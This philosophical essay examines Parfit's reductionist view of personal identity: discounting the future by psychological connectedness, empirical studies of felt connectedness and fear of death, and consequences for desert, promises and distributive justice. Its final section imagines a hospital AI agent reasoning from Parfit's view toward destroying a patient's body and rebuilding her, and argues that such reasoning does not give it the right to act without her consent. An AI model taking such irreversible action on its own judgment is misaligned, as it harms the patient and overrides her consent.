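Even if the Moderate Claim is correct, it doesn't follow that we should care equally about our whole future. According to the self-interest theory of rationality, each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that their own life go as well as possible. The theory therefore requires equal concern for every part of one's future. It lets us give less weight to a distant event because it is less likely to happen, but not because it is distant.

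Parfit agreed that mere distance in time can't matter. But psychological connectedness (the direct links of memory, intention, belief and character) is one of the two relations that give us reason for special concern, and it usually weakens over long periods. He argued that it therefore can't be irrational to care less about a time when connectedness will be weaker. The reduction in concern would be tiny over a month and perhaps small over a year, but could be large over forty years.

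Take the woman who, in the invented figures used earlier, starts with 1,000 direct connections and loses 30 per cent of those remaining every decade. She is now thirty. She can have a painful treatment next year, with 10 units of pain, or wait until she is seventy, when it will cause 15. After one year she will have about 965 of her present connections, and after forty years about 240. Parfit gave no formula, but he assumed that neither connectedness nor continuity matters more than the other. So suppose that half of her concern depends on continuity, which will hold fully at both times, and half on connectedness:

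- weight of next year's pain: ½ + (½ × 0.965) = about 0.98
- weight of the pain in forty years: ½ + (½ × 0.24) = 0.62

| How she weighs her future | 10 units next year | 15 units in forty years | Which pain concerns her more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal concern | 10 | 15 | The later one |
| Half continuity, half connectedness | 9.8 | 9.3 | Next year's, slightly |
| Connectedness alone | 9.65 | 3.6 | Next year's, by a long way |

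On the self-interest theory, she should have the treatment next year. On Parfit's view, it would not be irrational to wait, although she knows that waiting will be worse for her. If she divides her concern equally, waiting becomes irrational once the later pain exceeds about 16 units. If she counts only connectedness, the threshold is about 40 units. If she agrees with Perry, she will treat both pains as she would a stranger's and choose the smaller one. So the Extreme Claim can support the same choice as the self-interest theory, while the Moderate Claim allows her to do what is worse for her.

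Her discount rate would differ from an ordinary preference for good things sooner and bad things later. If she expected to keep the same loves, aims and memories until she was seventy, she would have no grounds for discounting the years before then. If she expected a religious conversion next month to change nearly all of them, most of the discount would apply from then on.

### Does this defeat the self-interest theory?

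A defender of the theory can say that all parts of a person's future are equally parts of *her* future. Parfit replied that this is true but trivial. In one sense of the word, all of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, including his children, his distant cousins and even the birds outside his window, since we share ancestors with other animals. If he plans to leave most of his money to his children, this doesn't entitle his cousins or the birds to equal shares. Similarly, it will be just as much her in forty years, but this doesn't show that she must care just as much about that part of her future.

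The defender could instead deny that a loss of connectedness makes any difference within a normal life. Parfit had once appealed to the general principle that when an important relation holds to a different degree, it is not irrational to think its importance differs too. Shelly Kagan objected that this begs the question against anyone who thinks connectedness is an exception. Parfit accepted the criticism and illustrated it with marbles. If every marble taken from a jar so far has been white, we can't argue that the black one now in our hand must be white because every marble is white. He still thought nobody could defensibly treat connectedness as an exception, and pointed to friendship, complicity and indebtedness, which can reasonably matter less when they hold to a lesser degree.

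These examples leave open the possibility that connectedness matters only up to a threshold, but Parfit's account of why we value it makes this unlikely. We want to keep our memories, loves and ambitions, and it is worse to lose most of them than to lose a few. A bridge's strength does matter only up to a threshold, since a driver has no reason to prefer a bridge twice as strong as the traffic requires. If connectedness were like this, the woman might have enough of it at seventy to justify full concern.

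If this is right, the self-interest theory has to change. In Parfit's revised version, a rational person's dominant concern should still be their own future, but they may care less about the parts to which they are less closely connected. He thought this no longer counted as a self-interest theory, because it allows people to knowingly act against their own interests. The Extreme Claim would also defeat the self-interest theory, because if we have no reason to give our own futures special importance, we can't be rationally required to do so.

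Parfit had other arguments against the self-interest theory that did not depend on personal identity. In one case that Chappell discusses, a man chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly, and would have had a good life without remorse if he had let them die. The theory implies that he is irrational, which is hard to believe. Parfit also argued that the theory is unstable because it treats "I" and "now" differently. Under the theory, someone can ask why they should make sacrifices for *other people*, but not why they should make sacrifices *now* for their own future.

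Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, found the case of the heroic death convincing and agreed that the self-interest theory is false, but he was not persuaded by the arguments about time. If someone finds it obvious that it matters whose pain it is and that it doesn't matter when the pain comes, Adams saw no special need for them to justify the difference. Parfit himself gave rational importance to pain and might give none to the smell of eucalyptus, without arguing for that difference.

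This point also applies to discounting by connectedness, or caring less about one's future as the psychological connections to it weaken. Someone might say that it simply matters that a pain will come in the same life, however much the person will have changed. Parfit can't demand a further justification for this if he offers none for the importance of memory and character. But he can ask whether it would still seem obvious to someone who fully accepted reductionism. If "the same life" means only that overlapping chains of connections link the person now to the person later, it is less clear why the strength of those connections shouldn't count.

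### Is this a licence for imprudence?

In Parfit's example, a boy starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that this may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If discounting by connectedness is rational, he might seem to be doing nothing wrong. This would count heavily against the argument, because ruining one's old age for a minor pleasure is among the clearest examples of irrationality.

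The argument permits some discounts but doesn't recommend any. Suppose the boy values the pleasure of smoking at 5 units, and there is a one in two chance that it will cause him 100 units of suffering. If he loses connections at the same rate as the woman, he will have 168 out of 1,000 left after fifty years. He should then count the risk as about 29 units if he weighs continuity and connectedness equally, or about 8 if he counts only connectedness. Both figures exceed the 5 units of pleasure, so to defend smoking he would need to discount his old age much more steeply than his loss of connections supports.

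Parfit also thought that some patterns of concern are irrational, even if they are sincere. Chappell describes Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on a Wednesday, though nothing about Tuesdays could justify this. Parfit later held that we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever we care about. The boy therefore has a reason to avoid the illness even if he feels no connection to the old man who will have it.

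Still, Parfit conceded that some great imprudence might not be irrational, and that the revised theory needs to explain when a discount rate is too steep. He thought we should instead criticize such imprudence as morally wrong. Whether or not that works, it does not fix a weakness in the worked example. As McMahan suggested, our concern about suffering may depend less on psychological connections than our other concerns do. It is understandable that the woman cares less whether her novel is in print when she is seventy, since she may no longer care about novels, but it is harder to see why agony at seventy should matter less to her because she will have forgotten what she did at thirty.

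### Living one life

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian moral philosopher, argued that the unity of a person's life comes from the need to act. She thought Parfit had missed this because he saw a person mainly as someone to whom experiences happen, and found no further fact that joined the experiences together. Someone with conflicting desires has only one body with which to pursue them, so they must settle the conflict and act as one agent. Korsgaard thought that the same practical need unites a person over time. Almost anything worth doing takes time, and someone who chooses a career or a friendship is already relying on a later self to carry it on. On her view, this need gives people reason to regard their futures as their own, even if they have no soul.

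This explains well why hardly anyone can live as a series of selves that take no interest in each other, but it is less clear that it requires *equal* concern for all of them. A woman who is writing a book needs to care about the person who will finish it in three years, but this gives her little reason to care about someone aged ninety, when all her present projects will be over. She could also write the book with someone else, and each would then have reason to want the other to stay healthy, without expecting to feel the other's pain. Parfit had already counted the connection between an intention and the act that carries it out as part of Relation R.

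Korsgaard's view improves on Parfit's in how it treats change. A student who spends ten years becoming a surgeon may lose many of her old beliefs and habits. If we only count surviving connections, she is as distant from her younger self as she would be if a head injury had caused the same amount of change. Korsgaard thought it mattered whether the person was the author of the change. The student chose to become this person, and she would be badly confused if she cared less about the surgeon because the training had worked. A reductionist can accept this by giving more weight to changes that carry out a person's own plans. The discount over a normal life would then be smaller than a simple count suggests.

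Susan Wolf objected that our reasons for caring about persons never depended on a metaphysical theory, so we shouldn't expect to lose them if we give up such a theory. We care about whole people, and our lives would be much worse if we cared only about closely connected stretches of a person's life. For example, a father who makes his six-year-old daughter practise the violin would let her play outside if he cared mainly about her as she is now. Much of what is good in being a parent, a friend or a spouse depends on caring about someone through great changes, and it seems reasonable to take the same attitude to ourselves.

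Parfit could reply that this shows only that it is *useful* to care about whole lives. It might also be useful to believe that one's work is brilliant, but that isn't evidence that the work is brilliant. This reply is good against the claim that equal concern would make us happier, but weaker against the example of the father, who doesn't care about the grown woman in order to improve his own life. He thinks her future is worth caring about, and reductionism gives him no reason to think otherwise. Wolf's argument therefore shows that it is reasonable to care about a whole life. To rescue the self-interest theory, the argument would also have to show that caring less about one part is irrational, and I don't think it does.

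### Do people care less when they feel less connected?

Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tested whether people already discount the future in something like Parfit's way. Their participants were 141 university students who were a week or two from graduation. Some read that graduating radically changes a person's core identity, and others read that identity stays much the same. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one of them would win a prize they had chosen. Those who had read about change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, while the others wanted $51.

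Bartels and Urminsky tested whether the students who read about change were less patient just because they were less sure what they would want in a year. In a version of the study with 118 young adults, some could put off choosing the shop until they received the certificate. Having this option made people more willing to wait, but reading about change reduced their patience by a similar amount whether or not they had it.

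In two other experiments, Bartels and Urminsky manipulated people's feelings of stability less directly, by asking how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay the same over the next year. Thinking of ten sounds harder, so people asked about ten felt less connected to their future selves. Among 97 students, those asked about ten reasons treated a dollar in a year as worth about 48 cents today, compared with 65 cents for those asked about two. The question had a similar effect on 71 adults when the delay was a year, but no significant effect when it was a month. In the last study, the researchers measured the connectedness of 57 students without trying to change it, and found that it predicted their patience three weeks later, with a modest correlation of 0.29.

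The experiments were small, and in most of them the manipulation explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's choices. An earlier study by Shane Frederick had found no correlation between connectedness and discounting. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making*, again found that people who felt more continuous with their future selves discounted less. But two attempts to repeat related work have gone badly:

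- Bartels and Urminsky (2015), in *To Know and to Care*, proposed that reminding people what else they could do with their money affects their spending differently depending on how connected they feel to their future selves. In a 2026 replication by Chandler and Kline Struhl, the reminder made people less willing to buy, but connectedness made no difference to its effect.
- *Letters to our Future Selves?* describes two preregistered replications of studies in which people wrote a letter to their future selves. The results cast doubt on earlier claims that this reduces delinquent decisions and risky investments.

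Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2011 experiments. The link between felt connectedness and patience is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Even a large and reliable effect would not show that people have reason to discount the future. Bartels and Urminsky call their claims "strictly descriptive", and note that such impatience could be justified only if people's beliefs about their connectedness are accurate. The students' actual connections to their future selves did not depend on which passage they read, so at least one group was wrong about how much it would change. The woman in the worked example keeps 96.5 per cent of her connections over a year, so even if she counted only connectedness, she would need about $4 extra to wait for a $120 certificate. The students who had just read that their identities were stable wanted $51, so most of their impatience must have had some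 other source, such as wanting to spend the money.

### The glass tunnel and the fear of death

Parfit found Reductionism "liberating, and consoling". When he believed in a further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel, through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls of the tunnel disappeared. He felt closer to other people, and cared less about the rest of his own life and more about theirs.

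Parfit's death also seemed less bad to him. Instead of thinking "I shall be dead", he told himself that no future experiences would be related in certain ways to his present ones. Some weaker relations would remain, since people would remember him and might act on his advice. By imagining that he was in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, he could also briefly "stun" his natural concern for his future, which he thought would be useful if he faced torture or a firing squad. He expected evolution to have given us special concern for our own futures whether or not it was justified, so he did not treat the strength of that concern as evidence for either claim.

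Parfit said that the view consoled him about death, but that it might affect others differently. The view may not support this consolation. Death ends nearly all of Relation R, so if Relation R matters as much as identity once seemed to, death is still as bad, and redescribing it shouldn't help. The redescription is comforting only if Relation R matters less than the further fact would have. His relief therefore fits the Extreme Claim, or a weak form of the Moderate Claim, better than it fits the hopeful view that we have lost nothing important.

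In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues looked for the same effect in people whose religion teaches that there is no persisting self. They surveyed Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, along with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans. Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, and how much they feared death because it would destroy the self. Some groups also imagined having a medicine that would give them six more months of life, and said whether they would give it to a stranger, who would gain more time from it in some cases and less in others.

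| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would keep the medicine even if the stranger gained over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | Christian 3.11, nonreligious 3.33 | Christian 25.7%, nonreligious 31.2% |

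Nichols and colleagues had predicted that the monastics would be the least afraid and the most generous, and were astonished to find the opposite. Of the monastics, 95 per cent said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with death, yet they feared the destruction of the self much more than any other group did. But their overall fear of death, which included fears about the effects on their families, was similar to that of most other groups. Belief in an afterlife does not explain the difference, since the monastics believed in one at least as much as the other religious groups did.

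The researchers suggest that the monastics sincerely accept the doctrine but still have a strong sense of being the person in their memories and plans. Buddhist philosophers similarly think that argument can remove a belief in the self learned from philosophy or religion, but that only long meditation can remove the innate sense of self. The monastics' answers about connectedness fit this explanation. All of them gave a score of zero for five years ahead, though a monk will presumably still have many of his present beliefs and habits by then, so they seem to have been answering from doctrine.

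These results count against any general prediction that people who deny the self will fear death less, but they don't show that the monastics had good reason to be afraid. They may also weaken one argument against Parfit, that the strength of our fear of annihilation is a sign that something deep is at stake. If Nichols and colleagues are right that memory and planning produce this fear even in people who sincerely reject a lasting self, we would probably feel it whether or not we had anything deep to lose.

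None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 long-term meditators, and 28.9 per cent described death as a natural process to accept without fear or attachment. Another 40 per cent thought that consciousness continues after the body dies, often because of what they had experienced in meditation. That belief is a different source of comfort from Parfit's, since he expected that no experiences after his death would continue his own.

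## What changes in morality if identity is not what matters?

Many moral principles are about people who last through time. We punish the person who committed the crime, and we keep a promise to the person who received it. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that giving up the belief in a further fact could change such principles in two ways. We would think personal identity is less deep, so we might give less weight to principles that rely on it. We would also think that what identity involves comes in degrees, so we might apply within a life some principles that we had applied only between lives.

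Christine Korsgaard accused Parfit of moving from facts about identity to claims about what people ought to do. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, answers that Parfit starts from reasons we already accept and uses the facts to work out how far those reasons extend. Anomaly adds that Parfit never thought reductionism was enough to justify a moral theory. Most of Parfit's moral claims are that a principle is more or less plausible than it would be if identity involved a further fact.

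### The laureate's crime

Parfit imagined a ninety-year-old man, who has rightly won the Nobel Peace Prize, confessing that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thought that the man may no longer deserve to be punished, because so few psychological connections link him to his younger self. He compared the laureate to a sane accomplice. Someone who only kept watch during a robbery deserves less punishment than the person who planned it, and what someone deserves for an old crime may likewise depend on how closely they are connected to themselves at the time of the crime. This may be so even if the crime was just as much *his*, since people who are all equally accomplices can still be complicit to different degrees.

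On this view, a convict can come to deserve less punishment while there are still other reasons to detain him. He may need reforming or be a danger to the public, depending on what he is like now. His punishment may also deter others, depending on how much potential offenders care about what will happen to them decades later.

The example is persuasive partly because of the prize. Suppose a second man took part in the same brawl and has since lost just as many connections with his youth, but only by growing colder and more selfish. Few people would think he deserves leniency for this. Our judgment about the laureate therefore seems to depend more on how he has changed than on how much. Parfit allowed that the nature and cause of a change in character might matter, but a simple count of connections leaves both out.

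Some writers have claimed that if there is no further fact, nobody deserves punishment for anything. In 1984 Parfit thought that one could defensibly accept or deny this claim. Two years later, Adams reports, he doubted that anyone could defensibly deny it. He imagined that the traveller in the Branch-Line Case had committed a crime before the scan. Most of us would say that the Replica on Mars is innocent because he is not the criminal. According to reductionists, the only reason he is not the criminal is that the connections between them lack their normal cause. But most of us would not say that this missing cause makes him innocent. Parfit concluded that we must think guilt requires a further fact, and that without one nobody is guilty.

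Adams called this "an outrageous argument". We can say that the Replica is innocent because he is someone else without committing ourselves to any theory of what being someone else consists in. Adams also pointed out that most of us think nations and institutions can be guilty, though hardly anyone believes in a further fact about nations. A government can owe reparations for what it did forty years ago, even if its identity consists only in the continuity of its laws, offices and citizens. This seems a decisive reply to the general claim that desert needs a further fact.

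### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known example about promises, a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

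Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, whatever the promise was. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. We make an exception for a smoker who has asked a friend to refuse him cigarettes, because craving clouds his judgment. The nobleman's judgment isn't clouded, but Parfit thought that his wife might still reasonably believe that he can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and the cynical man now asking her to break it is only his later self. She would be like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children.

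Weak connections could also affect the person who *makes* a promise. Parfit noticed that I can clearly promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children. But it is less clear that I can bind my own later selves, since we usually think that people can bind only themselves.

Adams tested the example by reversing the politics. Suppose the couple are arch-conservatives when young, and the wife promises her husband never to consent to a gift of land to the peasants. Years later, both have become liberals, and he wants to give the land away. Adams thought her promise would not bind her, though her husband has changed as much as Parfit's nobleman. Perhaps she is free only because the promise was a bad one, or because she has changed too. To rule these explanations out, Adams supposed that she had made the same promise to her father-in-law, who has since died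 and left them the land. Now she seems to have some obligation, even if the good of the peasants outweighs it.

If losing his ideals were like dying, the wife's promise to her husband should bind her in the same way as the promise to his father. The comparison is imperfect, because she may also owe the father gratitude for the land, but it suggests that we sympathize with Parfit's nobleman largely because we sympathize with his socialism. Adams compared the wife's commitment to a solemn vow. She should refuse to sign because signing would betray something that gave meaning to both their lives, which is a good reason even if her husband is the same person in every sense.

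### Can you wrong your later self?

Parfit thought that we should condemn great imprudence as immoral where we can no longer condemn it as irrational, and he suggested two ways to do this. We could say that a boy who takes up smoking acts wrongly simply because he adds to the suffering in the world, even though the suffering will be his own. Or we could say that he has a special obligation to his future self, like people's obligations to their children or patients. The boy cares no more about the old man he will become than about his friends' aged parents, and that old man, like future generations, has no say in what the boy does now.

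This change would strengthen the case for paternalism. We don't usually think we may force people to be rational, but we do think we may stop them from doing serious wrong. Parfit accepted that two familiar objections would still apply: it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and it is hard for others to know what is a mistake.

The comparison between a distant later self and another person is difficult to apply consistently. If a stranger borrowed money in your name and left you to repay it, that would be fraud. A student who borrows for her degree does nothing wrong to the graduate who will repay the loan, even if the degree changes her a great deal. She has authority over her own future that she doesn't have over anyone else's. Parfit could reply that he was condemning only great harms that people impose on themselves for no good reason. But the student's authority doesn't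 seem to shrink as the psychological connections to her later self weaken, as the comparison implies it should. The appeal to the sum of suffering avoids this difficulty, but a non-reductionist could make it too.

### Where lives begin and end

Parfit thought that reductionism supports judging an abortion by how far the pregnancy has advanced. An acorn becomes an oak tree gradually, and there is no first moment at which the tree exists. If a fertilized egg likewise becomes a human being and a person by degrees, we can think that an early abortion is not wrong at all, that a later one needs more and more justification, and that one near the end of pregnancy is seriously wrong. If a person's existence is instead all-or-nothing, it must start at some moment, and conception can seem the only plausible candidate, which would make abortion at any stage the killing of an innocent person.

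At the other end of life, someone may be in a coma from which they will certainly never wake. Parfit thought that the person has then ceased to exist, though the human being is still alive, and that we have no moral reason to keep the heart beating.

He did not think that reductionists must accept these views. Someone could agree that an embryo becomes a person gradually and still think it wrong to destroy an embryo that would have had a good life. Reductionism does remove one argument for the opposite view, because it lets us deny that each of us began at a precise moment.

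### The separateness of persons

Parfit's most ambitious moral argument concerns utilitarianism, which in its simplest form requires us to produce the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, however they are distributed. The usual objection is that this ignores the difference between one life and many. A doctor choosing an operation for an unconscious patient may rightly pick the one that causes the least total suffering, even if all of it will come in one week. Nobody thinks this unfair to the patient during that week. But fairness would matter if all the suffering fell on one patient so that others suffered less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that maximizing across lives affects many distinct people, rather than one person as it does within a life.

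John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He thought it extends to a whole society the way of choosing that is right for one individual. Thomas Nagel similarly argued that utilitarians treat the desires of many people as if they were those of a single "mass person".

Utilitarians count everyone's interests. Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, compared their method to majority rule, with each interest getting a vote in proportion to its size. A person can have all their interests counted and still be outvoted. Theories of rights instead give each person a limited veto over what others may do to them, and egalitarians give the worst off a prior claim. Nagel thought that all three views treat people as moral equals but differ on what each person can claim and how to combine these claims.

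Rawls suggested that utilitarians go wrong because they imagine themselves living everyone's life at once. David Gauthier suggested that they must think of mankind as a super-person. Parfit proposed another explanation, that utilitarians may be influenced by "not the conflation of persons, but their partial disintegration". If the parts of one life are less deeply united than we assume, it may matter less whether a benefit and a burden fall in the same life.

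### Equal or unequal shares

Whether this helps the utilitarian depends on two opposing effects. Suppose we must choose between two distributions of well-being, one with shares of 5 and 5 and another with shares of 2 and 10, which gives a larger total. In one version of the choice, the shares go to two people, Ann and Ben. In the other, both shares go to Cara, one in childhood and one in adulthood.

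We can represent a concern for equality by reducing the total benefit in proportion to the gap between the shares. If we subtract half a unit of benefit for each unit of the gap, the unequal distribution is worth 12 − (½ × 8) = 8, and the equal one is better because it is worth 10. If we subtract only an eighth of a unit, the unequal distribution is worth 11 and is better.

| How much each unit of the gap counts | Ann and Ben | Cara as a child and as an adult |
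|---|---|---|
| Half between people, nothing within a life (the ordinary view) | 5 and 5 | 2 and 10 |
| Half in both (wider scope) | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| An eighth in both (wider scope, less weight) | 2 and 10 | 2 and 10 |
| Nothing in either (utilitarianism) | 2 and 10 | 2 and 10 |

Parfit argued for widening the scope of distributive principles with a case in which we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child who is too young to take comfort in the benefit it will bring. The benefit would go either to the child in adult life or to the child's younger brother. Most people think the hardship can't be unfair if the same child benefits. But there may be few psychological connections between the child and the adult, and a reductionist can reply that the benefit will go only to the child's adult self. This takes us further from utilitarianism, because it gives the child a complaint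 that most people would not have recognised.

If reductionism also gives equality less weight, we may agree with the utilitarian. In the example, this happens when each unit of the gap counts for less than a quarter. Parfit gave no figures, and left open whether reductionism makes utilitarianism much more plausible or only a little. He thought it would still be implausible to give distributive principles no weight.

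### Why might equality count for less?

Parfit argues that the separateness of two people just is the fact that they are not the same person. So if personal identity is a less deep fact than we thought, the separateness of people is too. He also compares lives to the histories of nations. Suppose we can help only one of two nations, and we would relieve more suffering in the one that was more fortunate in earlier centuries. Most of us would help that nation, because we don't mind how suffering is divided between national histories. Reductionists may come to think the same about lives.

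Parfit also distinguished compensating for a loss from outweighing it, which his opponents tended to confuse. A benefit can *compensate* for a burden only if the same person receives both, but it can *outweigh* a burden on someone else, in the sense that we ought to choose it. So Ben's gain doesn't compensate Ann for her loss, but it might still outweigh it. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry wrote that the happiness of a million people fails to compensate for the torture of one. A utilitarian can agree and still ask whether the torture might be justified.

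The distinction is useful, but it only makes the utilitarian's answer possible. Someone who objects to burdening Ann can accept the distinction and still say that a burden needs a better justification when the person who bears it gets nothing in return.

Nagel thought that reductionism could affect only the scope of distributive principles, because facts about identity determine only the size of the units to which we apply them. Parfit answered that when we change our beliefs about the facts, it is often plausible to change the weight we give a principle too. He also considered a more extreme change in the units. If compensation over time requires a further fact, which reductionists deny, then no later benefit can compensate for an earlier burden, even within one life. Only the view a climber is seeing at that moment could compensate him for the freezing wind on his face. Under a principle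 of equality, we should then relieve the worst experiences, whoever has them. We also couldn't say that years of pain in one life are worse in themselves than the same amount of pain scattered over many.

In 1984, Parfit thought one could defensibly accept or reject this view, but the view fits badly with the rest of his position. He held that having someone in the future who is R-related to me is about as good for me as ordinary survival. Adams objected that it is then hard to see why a benefit to that person couldn't compensate me for a burden now.

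Parfit did not return to these arguments in his last book, *On What Matters*. The theories he defended there, including a version of the view that we should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject, had usually relied on the separateness of persons. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, argues that Parfit's versions do not. To show how this can work, Suikkanen describes two ways to total well-being. We can add up the well-being in each life and then combine the lives, or add up everyone's well-being at each moment and then combine the moments. Someone using the second method would not need to know whether two amounts of well-being belonged to two people or to one.

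### Steuwer's reply

In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) grants that Relation R is what matters prudentially but denies that this weakens the separateness of persons. Steuwer must show both that a whole life is still one unit and that different people are still separate units.

Parfit's reason for dividing up lives was that psychological connectedness weakens over time. Steuwer replies that continuity is the main part of what matters, and that the opposite view confuses two senses of "matters". It matters to a woman whether she develops Alzheimer's disease, since she dreads losing her memories and plans. But if she learned that she would develop it and then be tortured, she would be as horrified by the torture as if she were going to stay well, so the loss of connections doesn't seem to reduce her reason for concern. Similarly, parents may very much want their child to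 succeed, without loving the child less if this doesn't happen.

Continuity, unlike connectedness, either holds or doesn't. Steuwer considers the suggestion that it also has degrees, because a chain of connections could be only as strong as its weakest link. This would make St Paul's life, with its sudden conversion, less continuous than the life of someone who changed just as much through many smaller steps. Steuwer finds this hard to believe. If continuity is all-or-nothing and nobody actually divides, it holds throughout each ordinary life, and Cara's life is one unit.

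Steuwer then argues that continuity doesn't link different people. You may have the same opinions and habits as a friend, but you don't remember her experiences from the inside, and she can't directly carry out your intentions. Steuwer thinks that Relation R must include some first-personal connections like these, and different people could share enough of them only in science fiction. Parfit's feeling that other people had become closer to him was therefore not evidence that he was R-related to them.

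### How well can Parfit answer?

A defender of Parfit can resist the argument about Alzheimer's disease. As McMahan suggested, fear of suffering may be a special case. Parfit's imaginary immortals, who have little reason to care about their remote pasts, are a better test of whether continuity is enough. Continuity also depends on a threshold, which is a poor basis for a large moral difference. So Steuwer has not shown that connectedness is unimportant, and the case for applying distributive principles within a life partly survives.

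The argument about separate people is harder to resist. If we replace "the same person" with "R-related" in every distributive principle, the boundary between Ann and Ben stays where it was. They have no first-personal connections, so even someone who thinks only connectedness matters will find no gradual transition between them. In the actual world, weakening connections can divide a life into parts without joining it to another life.

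Parfit's best defence is that the boundary is in the same place but matters less, because a person's existence just consists in other facts. Steuwer answers that if persons are made of bodies and experiences as a statue is made of clay, they are real things and can matter. The *Mona Lisa* consists of pigments on a poplar panel, and nobody values it less for that. Parfit had said he meant a closer relation than this, one that is partly conceptual. Steuwer objects that such a relation would have to hold necessarily, but Parfit thought we might have had souls.

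This objection seems too quick, because Parfit can claim that the relation holds *given that there are no souls*. Even so, the defence shows only that moral importance belongs to the relations within a life, not to the further statement that they make up one person. Those relations still give us reasons to treat a life as a unit. John Broome argued that the world would contain just as much value if two unconnected people lived the two halves of one person's life. Steuwer answers that projects take time. If one person plans a cathedral and another, who has never heard of the plan, happens to build it, nobody has achieved what they set out to do.

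We can also test whether our belief in fair distribution ever depended on a further fact. Suppose we had found the evidence of past lives that Parfit imagined, and had all come to believe in souls. It is hard to see why burdening Ann for Ben's sake would then be *more* unfair. If it would not be, losing the belief in souls should not make it less unfair either. Parfit's comparative claim may still be true of people who based their objection to utilitarianism on souls, but Rawls and Nagel did not.

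### What people care about and what others owe them

Adams makes the more general point that division makes a great difference to rights and responsibilities, because our practices for assigning them assume that each past has at most one owner at a time. Suppose that the patient owned a house, had a job and was married. Lefty and Righty can't each have the whole house, and his wife has not agreed to be married to two men. Parfit considers it trivial that there are two survivors instead of one, because each is related to the patient in the way that gives him reason for concern, but that relation doesn't settle who gets the house.

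In ordinary life, too, people's claims don't always match their concerns. A woman who accepts the Extreme Claim, and so has no special concern for her own future, is still wronged by a thief who empties her pension. A father may care more about his son's future than about his own, but this doesn't entitle him to spend his son's savings. If the policeman from the brawl is still lame at ninety-five, his claim to compensation doesn't shrink because the laureate has forgotten the evening and become a better man. These claims depend partly on what people have done, promised or agreed to, and on what others may do to them without their consent. Relation R can be relevant to these claims, but it isn't enough to settle them. Even if a traveller is right to think that his Replica's life would be about as good for him as his own survival, it doesn't follow that anyone else may press the button for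 him.

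## What would an AI agent holding this view conclude about destroying a body and rebuilding its pattern?

In the teletransporter story, the traveller presses the button himself. Suppose instead that a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of a similar machine, which scans a patient, destroys her body and builds a Replica of her from the scan. The agent accepts what Parfit wrote in 1984 about identity and what matters. The agent could be right that the patient has little to lose and still have no right to start the machine.

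### The agent's reasoning

The agent could reason like this:

1. The patient's continued existence just consists in physical and psychological continuities. Once the agent knows exactly what the machine will do to her body and mind, "Will she die?" is an empty question.
2. The agent should therefore ask whether Relation R will hold between the patient and anyone in the future, how fully it will hold, and to whom.
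3. If the machine is certain to work, copies her exactly and makes only one Replica, R will hold fully between her and that Replica.
4. R is what gives her reason for special concern about the future, whatever causes it to hold.
5. So she will lose little or nothing that she has reason to care about for her own sake.

Anyone who thinks this concern depends on keeping the same brain will reject step 4. An agent that accepts the step should still say "little" rather than "nothing", because the patient may be fond of her old body, and the Replica won't remember anything she thinks after the scan. The conclusion is also only comparative, namely that the machine is about as good for her as an ordinary night's sleep.

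*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) formalizes similar reasoning. It defines what matters by how strongly something influences expected total utility, and replaces Relation R with a numerical weight. A programmer could build an agent around such a weight more easily than around a philosophical relation. But the agent would ignore anything its utility function left out, such as whether the patient had agreed.

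### From "little loss" to "permissible"

Step 5 is about the patient's interests. To conclude that it may destroy her body, the agent needs further premises:

- Any cause of Relation R is good enough.
- The only harm in destroying her body is the loss of what matters in survival.
- Her own wish to keep her body has no weight.
- Nothing but welfare counts morally.
- Someone will in fact rebuild her.

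Parfit asserted the premise about causes, which the agent has already used in step 4.

Parfit left the premise about harm open. In *Reasons and Persons*, he described three kinds of theory about what is best for someone and declined to choose between them. On a hedonistic theory, what is best for her is whatever would give her the most happiness, and forty happy years for the Replica may be as good an outcome as the patient could have. On a desire-fulfilment theory, it is whatever would best fulfil her desires throughout her life. If she wants above all to keep the body she was born with, destroying it could be very bad for her even though R holds. On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them, and the agent would have to decide whether losing her body is one of the bad things. So an agent could agree with everything Parfit said about R and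 still conclude that the machine seriously harms the patient.

Parfit thought it irrational to care a great deal about keeping one's body, but he did not hold that her wish has no weight. Other people may not ignore a wish just because it is irrational. If a patient refuses a safe blood transfusion because of a belief her surgeon considers false, the surgeon still may not give her one.

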